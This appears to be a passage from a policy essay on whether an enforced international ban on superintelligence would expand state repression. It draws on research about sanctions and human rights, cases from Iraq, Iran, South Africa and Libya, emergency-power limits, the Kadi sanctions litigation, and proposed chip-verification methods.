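From December 1996 the UN let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine. Outside the Kurdish north, Saddam's government still chose the suppliers and handed out the goods. A UN inquiry led by former Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker found in 2005 that Iraq had taken about $1.8 billion in illegal payments from companies in the programme. It estimated that Iraq had earned roughly another $11 billion by smuggling oil between 1991 and 2003. While teachers and doctors sold their furniture, this income let the leadership keep paying its guards.

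Even so, the Iraqi state became smaller. Saddam withdrew his forces from three Kurdish governorates, home to 15 to 20 per cent of the population. His army shrank by more than half, and he could not rebuild his weapons programmes. He also had less money, but the people he still ruled relied on him more for food.

The best-known claim about the sanctions on Iraq, that they killed half a million children, rests on false data. Researchers used a 1995 survey in Baghdad to estimate 567,000 child deaths. When interviewers went back to some of the mothers, they could not confirm many of the deaths, and some turned out to have been miscarriages or stillbirths. A much larger UNICEF survey in 1999 seemed to support the claim. It put deaths before age five at 131 per 1,000 births in the government-held centre and south in 1994–1999, up from 56 ten years earlier.

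Dyson and Cetorelli compared the 1999 survey with three national surveys carried out after the 2003 invasion. All three put child mortality in the late 1990s at about 40 per 1,000 and showed only a slight rise in 1991. The Iraqi government had supplied the field staff for the 1999 survey in the areas it controlled, and Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that it rigged the results to get the sanctions lifted. Saddam's control over the interviewers let him influence foreign debate about Iraq. Opponents of the invasion cited the false figures, and Tony Blair used them in 2010 to defend it.

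The correction does not show that sanctions were harmless. They sharply reduced imports of food and medicine, and Iraq made much less progress against child mortality than its neighbours did. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, which covers many countries, finds that sanctions harm health about as much as armed conflict does, and that American and other unilateral sanctions have particularly strong effects. That estimate does not depend on the Iraqi survey, but, as is usual in such research, it is hard to separate the effects of sanctions from those of the crises that prompted them.

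### Do sanctions make governments more repressive?

*Better or worse?* (Peksen 2009) found that sanctions from 1981 to 2000 led to more torture, disappearances, political imprisonment and killings by the targeted governments. The harm was greater when the sanctions were broad or when several countries imposed them. Repression increased even when the sanctions were meant to improve human rights.

Wood estimated the size of the effect with data on 157 countries from 1976 to 2001. He measured political terror on a five-point scale based on the US State Department's human rights reports. The scale runs from level 1, where the state rarely tortures or kills its citizens, to level 5, where it places no limits on its violence. For a government at level 4, he calculated the following chances for the next year.

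| Sanctions | Chance of moving to level 5 | Chance of becoming less repressive by one level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 53% |
| Mild American | 7% | 47% |
| Moderate American | 10% | 41% |
| Comprehensive American | 14% | 35% |
| Mild UN, mostly arms embargoes | 9% | 43% |
| Moderate UN | 16% | 33% |
| Comprehensive UN | 25% | 24% |

Comprehensive UN sanctions made level 5 repression, the worst level, five times as likely, although three in four governments under them would not reach it the next year. That estimate rests on only a few cases, including Southern Rhodesia, Yugoslavia and Iraq, all of which went through major wars. Wood found no clear effect when he looked at arms embargoes separately. UN sanctions on democracies reduced repression.

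Because repressive governments attract sanctions, Wood controlled for past repression and measured sanctions a year earlier. He acknowledged that he still could not fully separate the effect of sanctions from a decline already under way. *Precision-Guided or Blunt?* (2016) used a statistical method that also models which countries the United States chooses to sanction, and found no adverse effects on human rights. The disagreement suggests that the earlier estimates depend heavily on how researchers handle this problem.

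*Revisiting the Causal Links between Economic Sanctions and Human Rights Violations* found two ways sanctions can increase repression. They provoke protests, which governments then suppress, and they leave governments less able to screen and supervise their own agents. Amanda Murdie, who took part in the research, explains in the University of Georgia's *Why sanctions can worsen human rights abuses* that some abuses increase without any order from above because nobody is monitoring the police. In such cases, people suffer more coercion even though the government has less control over its agents.

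Newer research compares sanctioned countries with similar ones that were not sanctioned. Between 1990 and 2021, Western-backed sanctions over democracy or human rights lowered a country's score for electoral democracy by about 0.06 in the year they began and 0.08 in the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, Hungary's score fell by 0.05 between 2009 and 2010, when Viktor Orbán returned to power. Human rights also worsened, but that result is less reliable because the trend in the sanctioned countries was already different before the sanctions began. Asset freezes and travel bans, which governments increasingly used after about 2005 to spare ordinary people, did not clearly improve the results. E-International Relations' *The Underestimated Effect of Democratic Sanctions* is more favourable to sanctions meant to promote democracy.

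In a study of 182 countries from 1962 to 2022, *International Sanctions and Constitutional Compliance*, Gutmann, Langer and Neuenkirch (2026) found that whether sanctioned governments obeyed their own constitutions depended on the type of regime. The same economists report in *International Sanctions and Corruption* (2026) that Western and UN sanctions reduced corruption in democracies after three or four years, but that it returned to its earlier level once the sanctions ended. Sanctions on autocracies had no systematic effect on corruption. This is discouraging for enforcing a ban, since the governments hardest to deter may be autocracies.

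Sanctions against weapons programmes may do less damage than those that demand democracy. In exploratory tests covering 1990 to 2021, sanctions imposed for other reasons, such as weapons proliferation, corruption and drug trafficking, had no strong effect on democracy or human rights. A ruler can give up centrifuges and stay in office, but a free election might remove him. But the tests did not separate weapons sanctions from the others, and in Iraq the demand to disarm came with a trade embargo as severe as any.

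Sanctions under a ban on superintelligence would probably start with AI chips. Few households need them, so an embargo should cause far less hardship than cutting off food would. But a sanctioned government could decide which companies and universities got the remaining chips, and it might supply its police first.

### Iran after the strikes

Iran's government had a long record of repression before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. It cut off the internet for about a week during protests over petrol prices in 2019. The Norway-based group Iran Human Rights says government forces killed at least 551 people during the protests that began in September 2022, after a young woman died in morality police custody.

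Some measures were clearly responses to the June attacks. Iranian police said they had arrested about 21,000 suspects during the twelve days of fighting, including people accused of spying or of filming sensitive places. The government shut down almost all internet traffic on 18 June and said it was protecting the country from Israeli cyberattacks. Parliament then passed a law that extended the death penalty for spying and for other help to Israel, the United States and governments that Iran considers hostile. The law also made it a crime to send certain videos to foreign media, and it set prison terms for using Starlink, an American satellite internet service that can get round a shutdown. A constitutional review first sent the law back for being too vague, and it took effect in October.

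Executions are harder to attribute to the strikes, because most of the increase came before them. The UN human rights office counted at least 297 executions in the first half of 2024 and 612 in the first half of 2025, nearly all of them before the bombing. At least 975 people were executed in 2024, about 680 of them in the second half of the year. Iran Human Rights counted at least 1,500 executions in 2025 by the start of December, almost 900 of them after June, so the pace rose again from about 100 a month to nearly 180. Only around a dozen of those executed after June had been convicted of spying for Israel, and most had been convicted of murder or drug offences. The war may have made the courts harsher in general, but these figures are not enough to establish that.

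The government also sped up its existing campaign against Afghan migrants, many of whom it had already told to leave by 6 July. More than 500,000 left the country between 24 June and 9 July, according to the UN's migration agency, as officials and state media accused Afghans of spying for Israel.

UN sanctions returned on 28 September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of breaking the 2015 nuclear agreement. They banned arms sales and uranium enrichment and froze the assets of listed people and companies. American sanctions already blocked much of Iran's trade, so the main immediate effect of the UN sanctions was probably on confidence. A dollar cost about 1.1 million rials when the UN sanctions returned and about 1.4 million in late December, when shopkeepers in Tehran closed their stalls in protest. Years of inflation, corruption and mismanagement had also contributed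 to the currency's fall.

The protests spread across the country, and the government cut off the internet on 8 January 2026. Security forces killed thousands of people, most of them over the next two days. Officials put the death toll at 3,117, while the US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency had confirmed about 7,000 deaths by February. Sanctions seem to have contributed in the way the statistical studies describe, by worsening hardship that led to protests, which the state then suppressed. Iranian leaders blamed American and Israeli agents for the unrest, so the June war still gave them a pretext six months after it ended, although they had also killed protesters in 2019 and 2022, when Iran was not being bombed.

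Iran's government cut off the internet again on 28 February 2026, when the war that killed Ali Khamenei began. No uprising capable of overthrowing the government followed, and a clerical assembly chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba as supreme leader. In late April the UN human rights office said that since the war began Iran had executed at least 21 people on political or national security charges and arrested more than 4,000. Nine of the 21 were executed over the January protests. The government had arrested those nine before the war, though the war may have hastened their executions.

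### South Africa and Libya

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them. No other country has given up nuclear weapons it made itself. When the UN banned arms sales to South Africa in 1977, the government responded by expanding its arms company, Armscor, which later built the bombs. The embargo therefore increased the state's role in industry. Wider sanctions followed in the mid-1980s, mainly over apartheid, the system of white rule. Police detained some 26,000 people in the year after the government declared a national emergency in June 1986.

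President F. W. de Klerk ordered the bombs dismantled soon after he took office in 1989. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the Cold War was ending, so the government had less reason to fear an invasion. De Klerk also wanted to end South Africa's isolation and had begun to dismantle apartheid. Free elections followed in 1994. State power over black South Africans shrank greatly, but disarmament did not cause that. Both changes came from a government that had decided it could no longer rule as before, partly because of sanctions but much more because of resistance at home. The government kept the disarmament secret until March 1993, and officials destroyed most of the programme's documents.

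Libya gave up its weapons programmes in December 2003, and its dictator, Muammar Gaddafi, kept all his power at home. The United States lifted most of its sanctions the next year, and Western companies returned. One of them, the French firm Amesys, sold his government a system for monitoring internet traffic. In March 2004 British intelligence helped the CIA deliver Gaddafi's opponent Abdel Hakim Belhaj and Belhaj's pregnant wife to Libya, where Belhaj spent six years in prison. The British government apologised to the couple in 2018.

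The agreement that disarmed Libya made its government stronger at home for several years, because foreign states stopped punishing it and began helping it against its opponents. Those states could have made better treatment of Libyans a condition of lifting sanctions, but Gaddafi would then have had less reason to give up his weapons. He fell in 2011, when NATO aircraft supported a rebellion against him. North Korea has since cited his fate as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons.

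## Whether legal limits can contain the powers a ban creates

The governments that lifted their sanctions on Libya could have asked for better treatment of Libyans but chose not to. A middle view, between those of the critics and the defenders of enforced bans, is that such choices largely determine how a ban affects state power. A ban might require a police state or barely affect ordinary people, depending on its terms and who can hold officials to them.

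The best evidence for this view comes from countries that apply the same treaty differently. The same chemical weapons inspectors visit Britain and the United States, but an American factory owner can insist on a warrant, while a British one cannot. Governments also seem to have abused the Security Council's vague order on terrorism more than its precise one on weapons. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the legal limits. American law restricted searches long before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed, so a limit may work only where courts and legislatures are already strong, and copying it into a treaty would then do little for people in countries where they are weak.

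Limits on surveillance might even help enforcement. *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković's reply to Bostrom, proposes that researchers map which technologies lead to which others, so that governments could find the dangerous ones early and restrict only those. Ćirković also suspects that repression creates some of the people who would want to destroy civilisation. He names this effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. The novel isn't evidence of how often this happens, but if Ćirković is right, mass surveillance could add to the danger it is meant to reduce.

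It is easy to write a limit into a treaty. Judging whether it would restrain anyone requires asking who could invoke it, how much it would weaken enforcement, and whether governments have obeyed similar limits before.

### The draft agreement's own limits

Scher and colleagues rely on narrow scope, multilateral control and transparency to prevent abuse. The scope is clearest where their draft uses numbers. A company accused of training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP could dispute the figure in court, if its country's courts would hear the case. The limits on research have no such figure for an accused scientist to dispute, and the officials who interpret those limits could also propose changing them. However, a developer who knows a numerical limit can work just below it.

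The best-designed limit in the draft is that an urgent change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. An American president, by contrast, can continue the weapons emergency for a year by publishing a notice. The draft does not specify whether the director-general could reissue the same change on the thirty-first day. A sentence forbidding this would do little to weaken enforcement, since the Council could still make the change permanent.

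The draft provides transparency mostly between governments. The public would get detailed test results only if the director-general thought publication might be necessary to reduce the risk of extinction. Nobody would have to publish how many premises officials had searched or how many researchers they had questioned. Publishing these totals would hardly help a violator. The IAEA regularly publishes detailed reports on its work, even though it must keep industrial secrets.

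A state that used force under the draft would have to explain itself publicly. Governments usually do this anyway, because they have little to lose by it after an attack, but they choose which reasons to give and when. The Trump administration took eight weeks to publish its fullest legal case for the 2026 war on Iran. The draft might have allowed that delay, since it lets a state wait until security permits a statement.

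The rule against regime change has closer precedents. In 1991 the coalition that the Security Council had authorised to free Kuwait stopped fighting after Iraqi troops left, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power. President Bush had reasons to stop besides the mandate, including the objections of Arab allies and the prospect of a long occupation. In March 2011 the Council authorised force to protect Libyan civilians and ruled out a foreign occupation. A month later the American, British and French leaders wrote that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power, and NATO aircraft kept bombing until rebels had overthrown him. These cases suggest that leaders respect such a limit when they have little wish to cross it.

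Other members could complain about an attack that went too far. But the Executive Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against its own attack.

### When Washington and Beijing agree

A veto lets either great power block a plan it dislikes, but it gives no protection when both support the plan. The United States and China would fund the Technical Body and appoint its director-general, whom they could also dismiss. They could amend the agreement without anyone else's consent. If both wanted to restrict privacy software because it might hide training runs, no other member could stop them.

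The two governments might find it easier to agree about their own citizens than about each other. Each would gain from having few limits on how it treats its own researchers, and neither would gain much from defending the other country's researchers. Only states could bring complaints under the draft. The draft makes it a violation to punish or expose an informant, but it has no similar rule against using the research ban to jail a critic.

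American courts could restrain the American government, and Congress could refuse to fund it or pass the laws it wants. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. Other members could threaten to leave, but they would have to give up their large chip clusters if they did, so they would have much more influence before joining than after.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how countries might use their bargaining power before joining a ban. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts with no end date. Italy and other countries without nuclear weapons objected, and the final treaty ran for 25 years, after which members would decide whether to extend it. The countries without nuclear weapons also won a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament. The superpowers gave way partly because they needed the signatures of countries that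 could build a bomb, such as West Germany.

A ban on superintelligence would need the cooperation of the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and some arrangement with Taiwan, which manufactures most of those chips. Their governments could demand an independent reviewer or a vote on amendments in return. Scher and colleagues expect that states with particular influence over AI might join the Executive Council. But each new member would have a veto, which would make it harder for the Council to approve an inspection.

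### Renewals that become harder to win

In 2004 Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed a limit on emergency powers that he called the "supermajoritarian escalator". After a terrorist attack, the executive could act alone for a week, or for two if the legislature was not sitting. The emergency would then end unless a majority of legislators extended it for two or three months. The next two-month extension would require 60 per cent of the vote, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent.

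Suppose a president declares an emergency on 1 January while Congress is sitting, and the first extension lasts two months. The table shows only Senate votes and assumes all 100 members vote.

| Date of vote | Votes needed to continue | Senators who could end the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | 51 | 50 |
| 8 March | 60 | 41 |
| 8 May | 70 | 31 |
| 8 July, then every two months | 80 | 21 |

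At present the president can renew such an emergency each year without Congress, and ending it over his veto takes 67 senators and two-thirds of the House. Under Ackerman's system, Congress would have had to vote 192 times between November 1994 and November 2026 to keep the weapons emergency in force, and all but the first three votes would have needed an 80 per cent majority. From July 1995 onwards, 21 senators could therefore have ended it.

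It might have survived many of those votes, since 98 senators voted in 2017 for sanctions on Iran, North Korea and Russia. The escalator would probably end powers that divided the parties but leave in place those that mostly affected unpopular foreigners.

Ackerman also wanted opposition parties to hold a majority on the committees overseeing an emergency, with immediate access to all government documents. Otherwise an executive that needed their votes would be tempted to hide its mistakes. Such access helps only if legislators use it, and few senators read the full intelligence estimate before the Iraq war.

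Strict time limits have sometimes held. By Ackerman's count, Rome appointed about ninety dictators over three centuries, and none stayed in office beyond the six months allowed. More than a century after the office had fallen out of use, Sulla and Caesar, backed by their armies, revived it and ignored the limit.

South Africa's constitution has a milder escalator. A state of emergency lasts up to 21 days, parliament can extend it by up to three months with a majority vote, and each later extension needs 60 per cent. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, the government instead declared a state of disaster under an ordinary law that let a minister extend it a month at a time without a vote. The state of disaster lasted just over two years. An escalator can therefore restrain officials only if they have no easier law to use, and American presidents have many such laws.

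Ackerman recognised that officials who had emergency powers might use them for moderate crises. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, criticised talk of "leaving the Constitution behind" in times of danger. The usual alternative is to leave emergencies to judges, but Ackerman thought judges took too long to correct their mistakes. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld measures against Japanese Americans, and Congress did not compensate the people interned until 1988.

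The escalator would be a poor way to renew an entire ban on superintelligence. Ackerman designed it to end emergencies, and did not expect any government to keep 80 per cent support indefinitely. If the whole ban had to be renewed every two months, AI companies would know that they needed to persuade only 21 senators to put the United States in breach of its agreement with China.

The escalator would suit temporary powers better. Congress could put chip registration and routine inspections in ordinary law, and use the escalator for any special search powers officials needed to collect unregistered clusters. If officials finished within the 120 days that Scher and colleagues allow, the powers would need only two votes on the timetable above, the second at 60 per cent. If the work took two years, they would need twelve, nine of them at 80 per cent.

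### Yassin Kadi's eleven years on a list

Courts can also limit international security measures, even ones the Security Council has ordered. On 17 October 2001 a UN sanctions committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Osama bin Laden. Every UN member had to freeze his assets, and the European Union did so by adding his name to its own regulation, but nobody told him the reasons.

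Kadi sued in the European courts. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court’s ‘Kadi II’ judgment* (2013), a lower court ruled in 2005 that European measures carrying out Security Council orders were essentially immune from review. The Court of Justice overturned this ruling in September 2008. It had no power over the UN's list, but it annulled his listing on the European one because officials had violated his right to defend himself. The European Commission then sent him a summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and listed him again less than three months after the judgment. He won a second case in 2010, and the Court of Justice dismissed the final appeals against that ruling in July 2013.

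The last judgment set out how such a review should work. Officials must give the person at least a summary of the reasons and show that they are sound; he does not have to prove his innocence. Judges can examine secret evidence and decide whether it has to stay secret. If officials refuse to produce it, the judges must decide the case without it. One reason is enough to keep someone on the list if it is sufficiently detailed and proven. Most of the reasons against Kadi were detailed enough, but officials had produced no evidence for them.

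By then the victory had little practical value, because the UN had removed him from its list in October 2012. His first success had taken almost seven years and his last almost twelve. He did worse in the United States, where a federal judge upheld the American freeze in 2012 and the Treasury kept it in place until 2014. The accusations were much the same, but the American judge deferred far more to officials.

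The litigation did more for other people on the list. In December 2009, fifteen months after Kadi's first victory, the Security Council created an independent Ombudsperson to review requests for removal. According to the United Nations' *For Future Petitioners*, people on the list can apply directly, without a lawyer. Since 2011, a name that the Ombudsperson recommends removing comes off after sixty days unless every member of the sanctions committee votes to keep it or the committee refers the case to the Security Council.

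Of 102 decided cases, 71 (70 per cent) ended in removal from the UN's list (United Nations, 2024). These removals show that governments accept an independent reviewer's advice against their own earlier decisions. The figure does not measure how many listings were mistakes, because some of these people may have cut their ties with terrorists after the UN listed them.

The Ombudsperson covers only the list for Al-Qaida and Islamic State. People under UN sanctions over North Korea's weapons must use a weaker procedure. The office also exists only for fixed terms, and its term had been extended six times by 2021, according to the United Nations. The sanctions have no expiry date, so governments could let the office lapse and still keep the power to sanction people.

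European judges have reviewed sanctions against weapons programmes too. European Sanctions' *The ECJ’s judgment in Kadi II* (2013) reports that the General Court applied the same standard to sanctions over Iranian proliferation as to those over terrorism. Yves Bot, an adviser to the Court of Justice, called this too intrusive. In January 2013 the General Court annulled the listing of Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank accused of supporting the nuclear programme, for lack of evidence. The Court of Justice upheld the decision three years later, a month after the nuclear agreement lifted most European sanctions on Iran.

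A chip owner or researcher harmed by a superintelligence ban could try Kadi's approach and challenge the national law that implements it. The draft gives individuals no appeal. Review by an ombudsperson would not have to slow enforcement, because officials could act first and face review afterwards. The Court of Justice accepted in 2008 that officials need not warn someone before first freezing his assets, since he might move the money. A chip owner who won an appeal could switch the chips back on, but a researcher kept out of her field for eleven years could not recover her career so easily. A ban would therefore need strict deadlines for reviewing decisions about people.

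### Checks that reveal less

Engineers might be able to spare people much of this by designing checks that reveal only whether someone has broken the rules. For example, with 2025 methods, chips must exchange data much faster to train a model than to run a finished one. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that slow connections between chips could prevent training, and inspectors could check the cables without reading anyone's data. This would stop working if researchers learned to train models over slow connections. The draft restricts research on the subject partly for this reason, so this protection for computer owners' privacy would depend on limiting scientists' freedom.

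A server can also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. If the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software to track the location of its chips.

Checking what the chips have computed is harder. A device could regularly record a short code calculated from the model in use. Nobody could reconstruct the model from this code. The owner would declare what work the chips had done, and a computer that both sides trusted would repeat a random sample of it and compare the codes. Inspectors would learn whether the declaration was accurate without seeing the owner's data.

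Inspectors would need a large sample. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in about 2.8 hours, or 0.39 per cent of a thirty-day month. If inspectors divided the month's work into 10,000 equal parts, an owner hiding such a run would have to lie about 39 of them. Repeating 300 parts would catch at least one lie with a probability of about 1 − 0.97^39, or 70 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, the trusted computer would have to repeat about 740 parts, or 7.4 per cent of the cluster's work, which would require thousands of chips of its own. A longer banned run would be easier to catch.

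These methods are not ready. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip-based checks that could withstand secret cheating by governments. In late 2025, they knew of no significant progress. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. They think states could eventually verify an agreement this way, but they say engineers have yet to build or test much of the technology and warn that it would need protection against abuse.

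The danger of abuse is greatest if the hardware can shut chips down as well as report on them. The draft would allow remote switches, and its commentary describes two stronger options that the draft does not adopt. One would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, and the other would make chips stop working unless several governments renewed their licences. If hospitals and newspapers came to depend on AI, officials with such a switch could punish them without a search or a trial.

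Governments already worry about back doors in chips. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches and argued that adding them would help hackers.

A ban could require chips to report their use without letting anyone switch them off remotely. Officials who detected a violation would have to go to the building, where the owner could ask to see a court order. But a large cluster could pass the training limit before they arrived. A remote switch that worked only with the consent of several bodies, including a court, would be faster, but it would protect owners only if the court was independent.

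### An end date for a danger without one

Publishing the number of searches would barely hinder enforcement, but a fixed expiry date could defeat the ban. If a ban on superintelligence had to end after ten years, companies and governments could spend the last few years preparing to race to build it. A state that expected its rivals to start on the first lawful day would be tempted to start earlier.

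Legislators could let the inspection powers expire and keep the ban, as the 1987 missile treaty did, but later cheating would then be harder to prove. Ackerman opposed absolute deadlines such as the one in Poland's constitution, which limits an emergency to ninety days and one extension of sixty. He thought such a deadline invited officials to break the law if the danger was still real when the time ran out.

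The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25-year term offers a better model, because it forced a decision without requiring the treaty to end. In 1995, members without nuclear weapons used the deadline to get a commitment to finish a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996 and a resolution calling for a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In return, they let the Non-Proliferation Treaty become permanent. Governments finished the test ban treaty on time, but it has never come into force, and the Middle East zone does not exist. Members without nuclear weapons have had no comparable deadline to bargain with since.

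A ban on superintelligence could repeat such a vote every ten years and give every member a say. Its drafters would still have to decide whether the ban would lapse or continue if the members could not agree. If it lapsed, a minority could end it while the danger remained, and if it continued, a minority could keep the powers in place after the danger had passed. People who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone will prefer that the ban continue, while people who share Belrose's estimate of 1 or 2 per cent will prefer that it lapse.
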